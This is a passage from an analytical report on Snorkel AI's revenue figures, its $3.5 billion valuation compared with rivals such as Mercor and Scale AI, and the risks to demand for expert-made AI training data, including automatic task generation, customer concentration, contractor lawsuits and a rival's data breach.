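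It also lists 776 employees in November 2025, citing LinkedIn, although Business Insider reported that Snorkel had about 240 before the layoffs that September. LinkedIn's count may include outside experts who name Snorkel as their employer.

Investors valued Snorkel at $1 billion in August 2021, when GetLatka's own figure for revenue was $1.2 million. Since they had already paid for its prospects when it had little revenue, the May 2025 valuation is weak evidence for the higher revenue figure, even though that figure would make the valuation look more ordinary, at about nine times revenue instead of 65.

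The estimate of about $20 million is the better one to use. For $148 million to be right, Ratner would have had to understate the starting point badly. He had a reason to choose a low one, because it makes the growth look faster, but the new investors could presumably check his figures against Snorkel's accounts before paying.

### Whether the sales recur

A software subscription usually continues until the customer cancels it. If a hundred banks each pay $10,000 a month, the company can expect about $1 million next month too. Investors multiply that monthly revenue by twelve to get annual recurring revenue, and they generally pay more for it than for revenue from one-time sales.

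A lab that buys 5,000 coding tasks has no need to buy them again. It may well want harder ones, but Snorkel would have to win and produce that new order. A single large delivery can also distort a run rate. If a lab paid $12 million for an order that Snorkel delivered in one month, and Snorkel multiplied that month's revenue by 12, the order would add $144 million to the run rate.

Ratner called his figure an "annualized revenue run rate" and didn't claim it was recurring. Other descriptions in this industry are looser. In July 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that Mercor had reached $2 billion in "annual recurring revenue", while Riley describes the same milestone as annualized revenue. *Snorkel AI Raised $350 Million at a $3.5 Billion Valuation* warns investors not to infer recurring revenue from Snorkel's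 press release.

Some of Snorkel's sales may be more predictable than this suggests. For example, a lab could sign a year-long contract for a steady supply of tasks, or pay Snorkel to maintain an environment. The value of signed orders still to be delivered and the share of last year's customers who bought again would help show how predictable sales are, but Snorkel hasn't published either.

### What is left after paying the experts

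Suppose a lab pays a data company $100 for an hour of a lawyer's work, and the company pays the lawyer $70. The company's gross revenue is $100, and its net revenue is $30. Two companies with the same business could therefore report revenue figures that differ by a factor of more than three if one reports gross and the other reports net.

US accounting rules limit a company's choice of what to report as revenue. Broadly, a business reports the full price if it controls a product or service before passing it to the customer, and just its fee if it only arranges for someone else to supply it. But startups can choose which figures to give in blog posts and interviews, and they don't always explain them.

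Mercor's published figures are gross, so they include what contractors are paid. Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60 to 70% of what customers pay, and the rest has to cover Mercor's other costs and any profit. Sacra also puts experts' average earnings above $85 an hour. At a 60 to 70% share, a customer pays about $120 to $140 an hour for an expert who earns $85.

Ratner says Snorkel, by contrast, sells data products and doesn't bill for hours of labor, according to 張. The full price of a dataset is therefore Snorkel's revenue, and the experts' pay is one of the costs of making it. This suggests that the $375 million is a gross figure, so it's important to know Snorkel's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production. The company hasn't disclosed it.

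Ratner argues that selling products lets Snorkel pay experts more and still keep a healthy margin. In a hypothetical order, Snorkel agrees to supply a dataset for $100,000 and expects experts to spend 700 hours on it at $100 an hour. That costs $70,000 and leaves $30,000. If better software cuts the work to 350 hours, Snorkel can raise the experts' pay to $130 an hour and keep $54,500. A supplier that charged by the hour would lose half its revenue on the same job unless it raised its rates.

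Snorkel also bears the risk. If many tasks turn out to be faulty and the experts need 1,100 hours, their pay comes to $110,000 and Snorkel loses $10,000. A supplier that charges by the hour could bill for the extra time. Checking and repairing tasks is a large part of the work, so underestimating it could wipe out the profit on an order.

Computing is another large cost besides experts. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models (inference) as on its employees' salaries. Snorkel probably has a large computing bill too, since 中财网 reports that its production system combines human experts with thousands of specialized AI models. Replacing experts' work with software therefore saves money only if the software costs less to run than the experts' time.

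This is why Snorkel's margin is hard to guess from Mercor's. Snorkel may pay experts a smaller share of each sale because its software generates many tasks from each expert's work. It may also spend more on engineers and computing to build the product around that work. At the September run rate, a margin of 30% would leave $112.5 million a year, and 60% would leave $225 million. Snorkel would still have to pay researchers, sales staff and managers out of that.

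### The expected profit

Snorkel expects to make a profit in 2026 while continuing to hire. Reports of the interview don't specify which measure of profit the company means. Startups often use one that leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares, which can be large. A company can also bring in more cash than it spends in a year without making an accounting profit, such as when customers pay for data in advance.

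A profit for the whole of 2026 would be harder than a profit in the month of the announcement, because later months would have to make up for any losses at the start of the year. If revenue grew steadily at 27% a month, January brought in only about $4.5 million. If the forecast proves correct for the full year, Snorkel's margin is probably decent, though it could instead have a thin margin and low overheads.

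Mercor's experience suggests that this kind of business can at least cover its costs. According to Sacra, Mercor made a $6 million profit in the first half of 2025 and was reported to be generating cash in early 2026. The profit was small compared with its full-year gross revenue of about $361 million. Both companies are young and growing fast, so their current profits may be a poor guide to what they would earn in a slower market.

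A profitable company may still need a lot of cash to grow. Experts expect to be paid soon after they do the work, while a large customer may take months to pay. If Snorkel had $31 million in monthly sales, spent 60% of that on experts and waited two months for customers to pay, it would have about $37 million tied up at any time. Doubling its sales would double that amount. The new financing could cover such delays many times over, so Snorkel presumably has larger plans for most of it.

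### What the $3.5 billion price means

The new valuation is about 2.7 times the May 2025 figure of $1.3 billion, given in Snorkel AI's *Building the AI data development platform for specialized AI*, and about 9.3 times the September run rate. Investors call the second ratio a revenue multiple.

The earlier multiple was much higher. Snorkel's run rate was only about $20 million several months after the May round, so the $1.3 billion valuation was roughly 65 times revenue. Since then, revenue has grown about eighteenfold, while the valuation has less than tripled. In 2025, investors were paying mostly for expected growth, and much of that growth has now happened. They may also value a dollar of data sales less than a dollar of software subscriptions.

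If the $3.5 billion is post-money, as 中财网 reports, Snorkel was worth $3.15 billion without the new money, about 2.4 times its 2025 valuation of $1.3 billion. That ratio is a better estimate of the gain per share for earlier investors than the 2.7-fold increase, provided that the $1.3 billion was also post-money and Snorkel issued no other shares between the rounds. It probably issued some to employees, which would make the gain slightly smaller.

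If the $3.5 billion valuation includes the new investment, the $350 million bought 10% of the company. If it excludes the investment, the company was worth $3.85 billion afterward and the stake was 9.1%. Some of the buyers already owned shares, so new investors received only part of this stake.

It is less certain that all the money went to Snorkel. In some rounds, investors also buy existing shares from employees or earlier backers, often through a tender offer, which invites shareholders to sell at a set price. That money goes to the sellers, not the company. Foody writes that Mercor's $750 million round in November 2026 included an employee tender, and Riley notes that Mercor hasn't disclosed how the total was divided.

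Snorkel AI said in its press release that it "raised $350 million", which would normally mean that the company received the money. But Mercor also spoke of raising its $750 million, so the word doesn't prove that Snorkel received the full amount. Coverage of Snorkel's round doesn't mention a tender, and the plans for spending the money suggest that most of it was new capital. It is still not established whether all the shares were new.

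If existing shareholders had sold $100 million of their shares as part of the $350 million round, at the same price as the new shares, the buyers would still own 10% of the company. But Snorkel would have received only $250 million, and new shares would make up about 7% of the company instead of 10%.

Such a valuation also tends to overstate what the company would sell for. Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which let them get their money back before founders and employees are paid if the company sells for a low price. The headline figure is the price of these better-protected shares multiplied by the total number of shares, including ordinary ones without the same rights. This is normal for startups, but it is one reason to treat $3.5 billion as the price set in a particular deal.

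### Comparison with rivals

Mercor is the best comparison because its latest valuation and revenue figures are less than two weeks apart. For Surge and Scale AI, the latest revenue figures come from Kourabi and Patel.

| Company | What it mainly sells | Latest valuation | Latest revenue | Gross or net | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | Finished datasets, tasks and environments | $3.5 billion, September 2026 | $375 million run rate, September 2026 | Probably gross | 9.3 |
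| Mercor | Experts' work, model evaluations and environments | $20 billion, November 2026 | $3 billion run rate, end of October 2026 (Sacra's estimate) | Gross | 6.7 |
| Surge AI | Expert-made data and environments | No current figure | Close to $1 billion run rate, January 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Scale AI | Labeled data and contractors' work | About $29 billion, June 2025 | More than $1.4 billion, all of 2024 | Not stated | Up to 21 |

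It is hard to say whether Snorkel's multiple is high or low for the industry without current figures for three other rivals, Handshake, micro1 and Turing.

By these figures, investors paid about 40% more per dollar of revenue for Snorkel than for Mercor. However, Sacra's $3 billion is an outside estimate. Mercor's own latest figure, the $2 billion that Foody announced for June, gives a multiple of 10, slightly above Snorkel's. That figure was about five months old by the November round, so Mercor's true multiple is probably lower.

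The two companies' margins could explain the difference. If contractors receive 60 to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue, Mercor keeps between $900 million and $1.2 billion a year at the October rate, and its valuation is 17 to 22 times that amount. Snorkel's valuation would be in the same range if it kept between 42 and 56 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying its experts. Snorkel's investors paid a higher multiple than Mercor's if it keeps only 30 cents (about 31 times), and a lower one if it keeps 70 cents (about 13 times).

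Snorkel's faster growth is another possible reason for its higher multiple. Its run rate rose by an average of about 27% a month over the year, while Mercor's rose by roughly 10% a month between June and the end of October. If both grew at those rates for another three months, which is far from certain, Snorkel's valuation would be about 4.5 times its new run rate and Mercor's about five times. But larger companies usually grow more slowly in percentage terms. Mercor added about $1 billion in annualized revenue between June and the end of October, nearly three times Snorkel's total run rate.

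Mercor's multiple has also fallen. In October 2025, investors valued the company at $10 billion, about 13 times the run rate it reached two months later. Its valuation has since doubled, while its run rate has roughly quadrupled. Snorkel's multiple fell further, which suggests investors in both companies expect growth to slow or have become more cautious about what data revenue is worth.

Mercor's and Snorkel's products are becoming more alike. Mercor started as a recruiting business and still relies on a network of more than five million experts. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practice. Mercor now builds custom tests for large companies and helps them train their own models. Snorkel sells similar tests and environments, so the distinction between selling labor and selling products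 can't fully explain a difference in the companies' multiples.

Scale's multiple of 21 is the least useful one in the table. Meta set the price in a deal that also brought it Scale's chief executive, so it was paying for more than a share of future profits. Scale also lost major customers soon afterwards. Its revenue figure covers a full year that ended months before the deal, whereas Snorkel's and Mercor's figures are run rates. GetLatka lists revenue of $2 billion for Scale, which appears to be more recent, but it gives no date, and its Snorkel figures are a reason for caution.

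Scale's valuation was 21 times its full-year revenue. Two estimates that assume steady growth put Snorkel's revenue for the year before the round at $138 million and $213 million, which would make its valuation 16 to 25 times revenue on the same basis. Most of the apparent difference between Snorkel's 9.3 and Scale's 21 may therefore come from how each revenue figure was calculated.

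## Could the demand for expert-made data fall?

Snorkel has to keep winning new orders to justify its valuation, because a lab that has bought a set of tasks doesn't need to buy it again. The most direct threat to those orders is that AI models could write and grade the tasks themselves. Labs could also switch suppliers or do the work in-house. Lawsuits and a data breach have already caused trouble for Snorkel's rivals.

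### Tasks that models write

Researchers already use software to make coding tasks in large numbers. *CUA-Gym*, a May 2026 paper on training agents to use desktop programs, describes the usual method. The software changes a working program or file, then automatically checks what the agent does with it. For example, it could delete a line from a working payroll program and ask a model to repair it. The tests that passed before the deletion then show whether the repair works.

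This partly answers Ratner's argument that a model can't write its own training material in a subject where it lacks expertise. A model can remove a line to create a problem that it couldn't solve, because the removed line supplies the answer. The same method might work for some legal tasks, such as finding a clause that software has altered to contradict another. It wouldn't help decide which of two sound contracts protects a client better.

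Large numbers of such tasks are useful. According to *CUA-Gym*, two projects that generate coding tasks, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, found that models were still improving at tens of thousands of tasks. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tasks produces roughly the same gain. If going from 1,000 tasks to 10,000 added five points to a model's score, another five points would take 90,000 more tasks. Those would cost $90 million at $1,000 each, a price within the range that Epoch AI heard from the industry, or $90,000 if software could make them for $1 each.

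Simulated websites could get cheaper too. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes an experiment with 500 website designs, 350 of them for training. Labs have often paid $20,000 for a copy of a website, and at that price the training sites alone would cost $7 million, although research sites are probably simpler than the ones labs buy. The paper is mainly about quality, because a generated site can look right but behave wrongly. It compares training on unchecked and verified sites, and one of its measures is how often a person can complete the tasks.

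Most automatic methods are weakest at checking answers. The September 2026 paper *AutoGym* notes that models can generally solve tasks that another model of the same class wrote in a single step, and that developers often have to rely on a model's judgment of whether an answer is correct, which can be wrong. *CUA-Gym* reports that an earlier system, ZeroGUI, used a model to judge its agents' work, and that rewards for failed attempts made training unstable. *AutoGym* tries to avoid both problems by first writing a blueprint that specifies the valid solutions and how to check for them. The software then builds the environment around the blueprint and adds distractions.

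*Envs-FORGE* (2026) uses a stricter filter. A model rewrites an existing task's instructions, files, reference solution, tests and simulated computer together, and the new task enters the training set only if its reference solution passes its tests. This removes many broken tasks, but because one model writes both the solution and the tests, both can contain the same error. For example, if both are written as though a refund never changes the sales tax owed, the task will pass, even though a tax accountant would notice the mistake.

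Some projects use a little human work to guide a lot of automatic work. For *Fara-1.5* (2026), researchers recorded people using real applications, then had software build replicas, usually in three to five rounds of correction. They made six environments this way, including an email program, a calendar and a marketplace. A language model wrote the tasks, imitating a few human-written examples in each category.

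According to 張, Ratner disputes the idea that synthetic data will replace experts. He says people will be involved in all the data that labs use for the foreseeable future, and that all of it will also need automation because the data keeps getting more complex. On Chain of Thought, he compared the pitch that models can simply generate their own data to a "free energy machine". He has worked on synthetic data for almost 15 years, but he also has a commercial interest in this answer because Snorkel sells a combination of experts and software.

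The answer could also be true and still be bad news for experts, because it leaves open how much work they would do. Suppose 1,000 tasks take ten hours of expert time each, or 10,000 hours in all. If experts instead write 20 examples at ten hours each and spend half an hour checking each of 1,000 generated tasks, the total is 700 hours. Experts would still be involved in every task, but they would do 93% less work.

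Snorkel could profit from such a change if its prices held up, because it sells finished data rather than experts' hours. But labs could do the same thing themselves, since they have strong models and can read the same papers. A lab might prefer to hire experts directly for 700 hours than pay a supplier to manage them.

### A few large customers

The best evidence on who buys this data comes from Mercor. Companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, provided about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the financial documents that Weinberg and Hornstein describe. That was roughly $559 million, while all other customers provided $55 million. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

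The market for environments also has few buyers. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Wing VC estimates that Anthropic was the largest buyer of environments for coding and computer use, spending tens of millions of dollars a year. Wing VC expected that spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Kourabi and Patel think OpenAI spends more than Anthropic on data, but their comparison covers more kinds of data.

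Snorkel has not disclosed its customer mix. The logos of Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI appear on its home page, but they are grouped with four universities under the word "partner", so the page doesn't show which of them buy data or how much they spend.

To see why the mix matters, suppose one lab accounts for 40% of Snorkel's $375 million run rate. Suppose also that producing the data costs half of what customers pay, and that salaries, offices and research cost another $120 million a year. If the lab leaves, Snorkel can stop paying experts for that lab's orders, but it can't cut the other costs right away.

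| Annual rate | Before the lab leaves | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $375 million | $225 million |
| Cost of producing data | $187.5 million | $112.5 million |
| Other costs | $120 million | $120 million |
| Profit or loss | $67.5 million profit | $7.5 million loss |

Sales to the remaining customers would have to grow by 67% to return to $375 million. That would take a little over two months at Snorkel's recent average growth of 27% a month, but more than ten months at 5% a month. Losing a large customer is therefore much less dangerous while the market is growing quickly than after growth has slowed.

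Scale AI lost several labs as customers after its deal with Meta. A lab might also leave simply because it has finished a project or found that another supplier's tasks improve its model more.

Having more customers would only partly protect Snorkel. If five labs each provided 20% of its sales, it could survive losing one, but all five might adopt automatic task generation in the same year. New labs broaden the market slightly. Mercor, for example, also sells to Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, which develops open-source models.

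### Labs that do the work themselves

Meta has started making some of its own training data. In April 2026 it told staff that it was installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. The tool is called the Model Capability Initiative, according to a Reuters report on the internal memos, carried by Khaleej Times as *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). It runs on work-related apps and websites, takes occasional screenshots, and is meant to help Meta build agents that can do office work.

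Meta described its plan to record employees' mouse movements and keystrokes as part of a larger effort. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the company would collect more data internally, according to the Reuters passage in Slashdot's *Meta To Start Capturing Employee Mouse Movements, Keystrokes For AI Training Data*. Meta also promised not to use the recordings to judge employees' performance.

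A company with thousands of office workers can collect this kind of data for far less than it would cost to buy. The recordings could teach an agent how people move between a spreadsheet and an email, so they overlap with what suppliers of simulated offices sell. They are less of a threat to Snorkel's work in medicine or law, because few of Meta's employees practice medicine. The recordings also lack a rubric explaining which parts of the work were good.

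Some Chinese labs may rely on their own staff even more. According to tomwong001's online notes, *The data industry is still immature*, these labs have found outside data relatively poor, so their researchers spend a lot of time building environments by hand. ByteDance and Alibaba have internal teams of annotators to help. One person's notes are weak evidence, but they describe a real alternative to buying data.

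US labs have outsourced much of the work because it is slow and dull. Kourabi and Patel give the example of copying existing websites, which takes a lot of routine software engineering. This reason is getting weaker as AI agents take over more of that engineering. OpenAI is aiming for autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. A system that could do research could presumably also build a practice website, though it would still need someone to explain, for example, how a hospital handles a disputed bill.

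A supplier can also be cheaper because it can sell the same product several times. If an environment costs $100,000 to build and five labs pay $30,000 each, the supplier makes a $50,000 profit and each lab saves $70,000 compared with building it alone. Ratner complained on Chain of Thought about startups that build a quick copy of a business program and sell it to ten labs. Snorkel can do less of this with its custom work, which it keeps private for each customer.

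Labs can reduce Snorkel's profits without leaving it, by using the competition among dozens of suppliers to ask for lower prices. Suppose Snorkel sells a task for $1,000 and spends $600 making it. If the price falls by 20%, Snorkel's margin drops from $400 to $200, and it has to sell twice as many tasks to earn the same profit. Better automation might also lower the cost, but competitors would have access to much of the same technology.

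Wing VC writes that labs choose data suppliers largely for the effect on their research. A lab can easily spend more on the computing to train on a task than on the task itself, so saving $200 on a task is a bad deal if the cheaper one has a faulty grader. Snorkel can therefore resist price cuts if its data is clearly better, but no public comparison shows that it is.

### Contractor disputes and stolen data

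Data companies depend on large numbers of workers, usually independent contractors. Steve McKinney, a former worker, challenged this arrangement in a class action against Scale AI, filed in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that Scale took regular screenshots of workers' computers and cut their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated. He argued that the company should have treated them as employees, entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and breaks.

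California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business doing that kind of work. A company that sells training data would find it hard to argue that making training data is outside its usual business.

Scale denied the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million. The court has preliminarily approved the settlement, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale in California between December 2020 and February 2026, including those hired through two other firms. It doesn't establish whether the workers were employees.

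The lawsuit named Scale, its top executives and the staffing firm HireArt, but not Snorkel. Snorkel works with tens of thousands of experts, however, and any it hires as contractors in California could raise the same question. A lawyer with her own practice who writes a few tasks on weekends looks more independent than someone who labels images all day under surveillance, but Snorkel would still have to meet all three parts of the test.

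The direct cost was small for a company that Meta's deal had valued at about $29 billion. A ruling that such workers are employees could cost the industry much more, because companies would have to pay overtime and expenses on every future project. They might pass some of that cost on to the labs, which would make automatically generated tasks more attractive.

Mercor had a data breach in March 2026. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source program that companies use to connect their software to AI models. They reportedly took several terabytes of data, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing Mercor. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* mentions unconfirmed reports that the attackers may have obtained customers' datasets and information about those customers' secret AI projects.

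Such a leak could be worse for a lab than losing personal records, because the lab's training tasks reveal its plans. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

Mercor faced at least seven class actions by April 23, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The plaintiffs in the first four were contractors who had found work through its platform, according to HR Dive. The suits allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. One of the earliest, *Deboni v. Mercor*, names only Mercor and not the developer of LiteLLM, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, so a data company can be sued over a weakness in software it didn't write.

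The suits are against Mercor, and none of these accounts connects Snorkel to the breach. Snorkel could benefit if labs split their orders among more suppliers to limit what any one could leak. But it holds the same kinds of secrets as Mercor, so a breach of its own could drive customers away. Labs might also respond to breaches by keeping their most sensitive work in-house.

So far, the damage to Mercor seems limited. *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026) reported in July that the company was seeking $500 million at a $20 billion valuation, twice its value at the time of the breach. Mercor raised $750 million at that valuation in November, and its revenue grew quickly despite the breach.

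### Why demand could last

Training tasks lose value as models learn to solve them, so labs need a steady supply of harder ones to keep improving their models. This makes repeat orders likely as long as labs use the current training methods. But experts may not write the new tasks, since software can already produce many coding tasks. Programming is one of the fields where Snorkel's customers want the most data, so automation could affect an important part of its business first.

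Experts have a stronger position in fields where the necessary knowledge isn't written down. On Chain of Thought, Ratner mentioned gardening and woodworking as well as law and finance, and said the range would keep growing as people tried to use AI in every part of life. His host cited the delivery company DoorDash, which in March began paying its couriers to record video, audio and photos for training AI and robots. Couriers know how to find the right entrance to an apartment block, which a language model can't learn by generating more text.

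Pay is another sign of demand. In October, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for lawyers to help train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). That is more than four times the average of about $85 an hour that Mercor's experts earn, according to Sacra. An advertised maximum is a poor guide to typical pay, but labs would have no reason to pay such rates if their models could already do the work. High pay also gives labs a strong reason to find a cheaper method.

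Labs will probably still need people to test their models even if software takes over much of the training. A model that writes both its training tasks and its tests could repeat the same mistake in each, as with the sales tax example, and a separate test by accountants could reveal it. But testing uses far fewer tasks than training. If a lab replaced an order for 20,000 training tasks with one for 1,000 test tasks, Snorkel would have to charge 20 times as much per task to earn the same revenue.

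The industry has already been through one such change. Ratner said on the podcast that the era of paying crowds to label traffic lights was over and that such data was no longer valuable. Suppliers found new business by moving to harder work, as Snorkel did in 2025. This is encouraging for overall demand, but some suppliers may not manage the next change.

According to 中财网, Snorkel also plans to expand its work for businesses and governments. This could make it less dependent on the labs. These customers often need data about their own rules and records, which no lab could generate without access to those rules and records. An insurer that changes its claims policy needs new tests for its agent, even if the underlying AI model stays the same.

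For now, customers that don't make foundation models probably can't replace a large lab. If Snorkel had the same customer mix as Mercor, about 9% of its run rate, or $34 million a year, would come from them. That is more than Snorkel's entire run rate a year earlier, but less than a quarter of the $150 million it would lose if a lab that accounted for 40% of its sales left.
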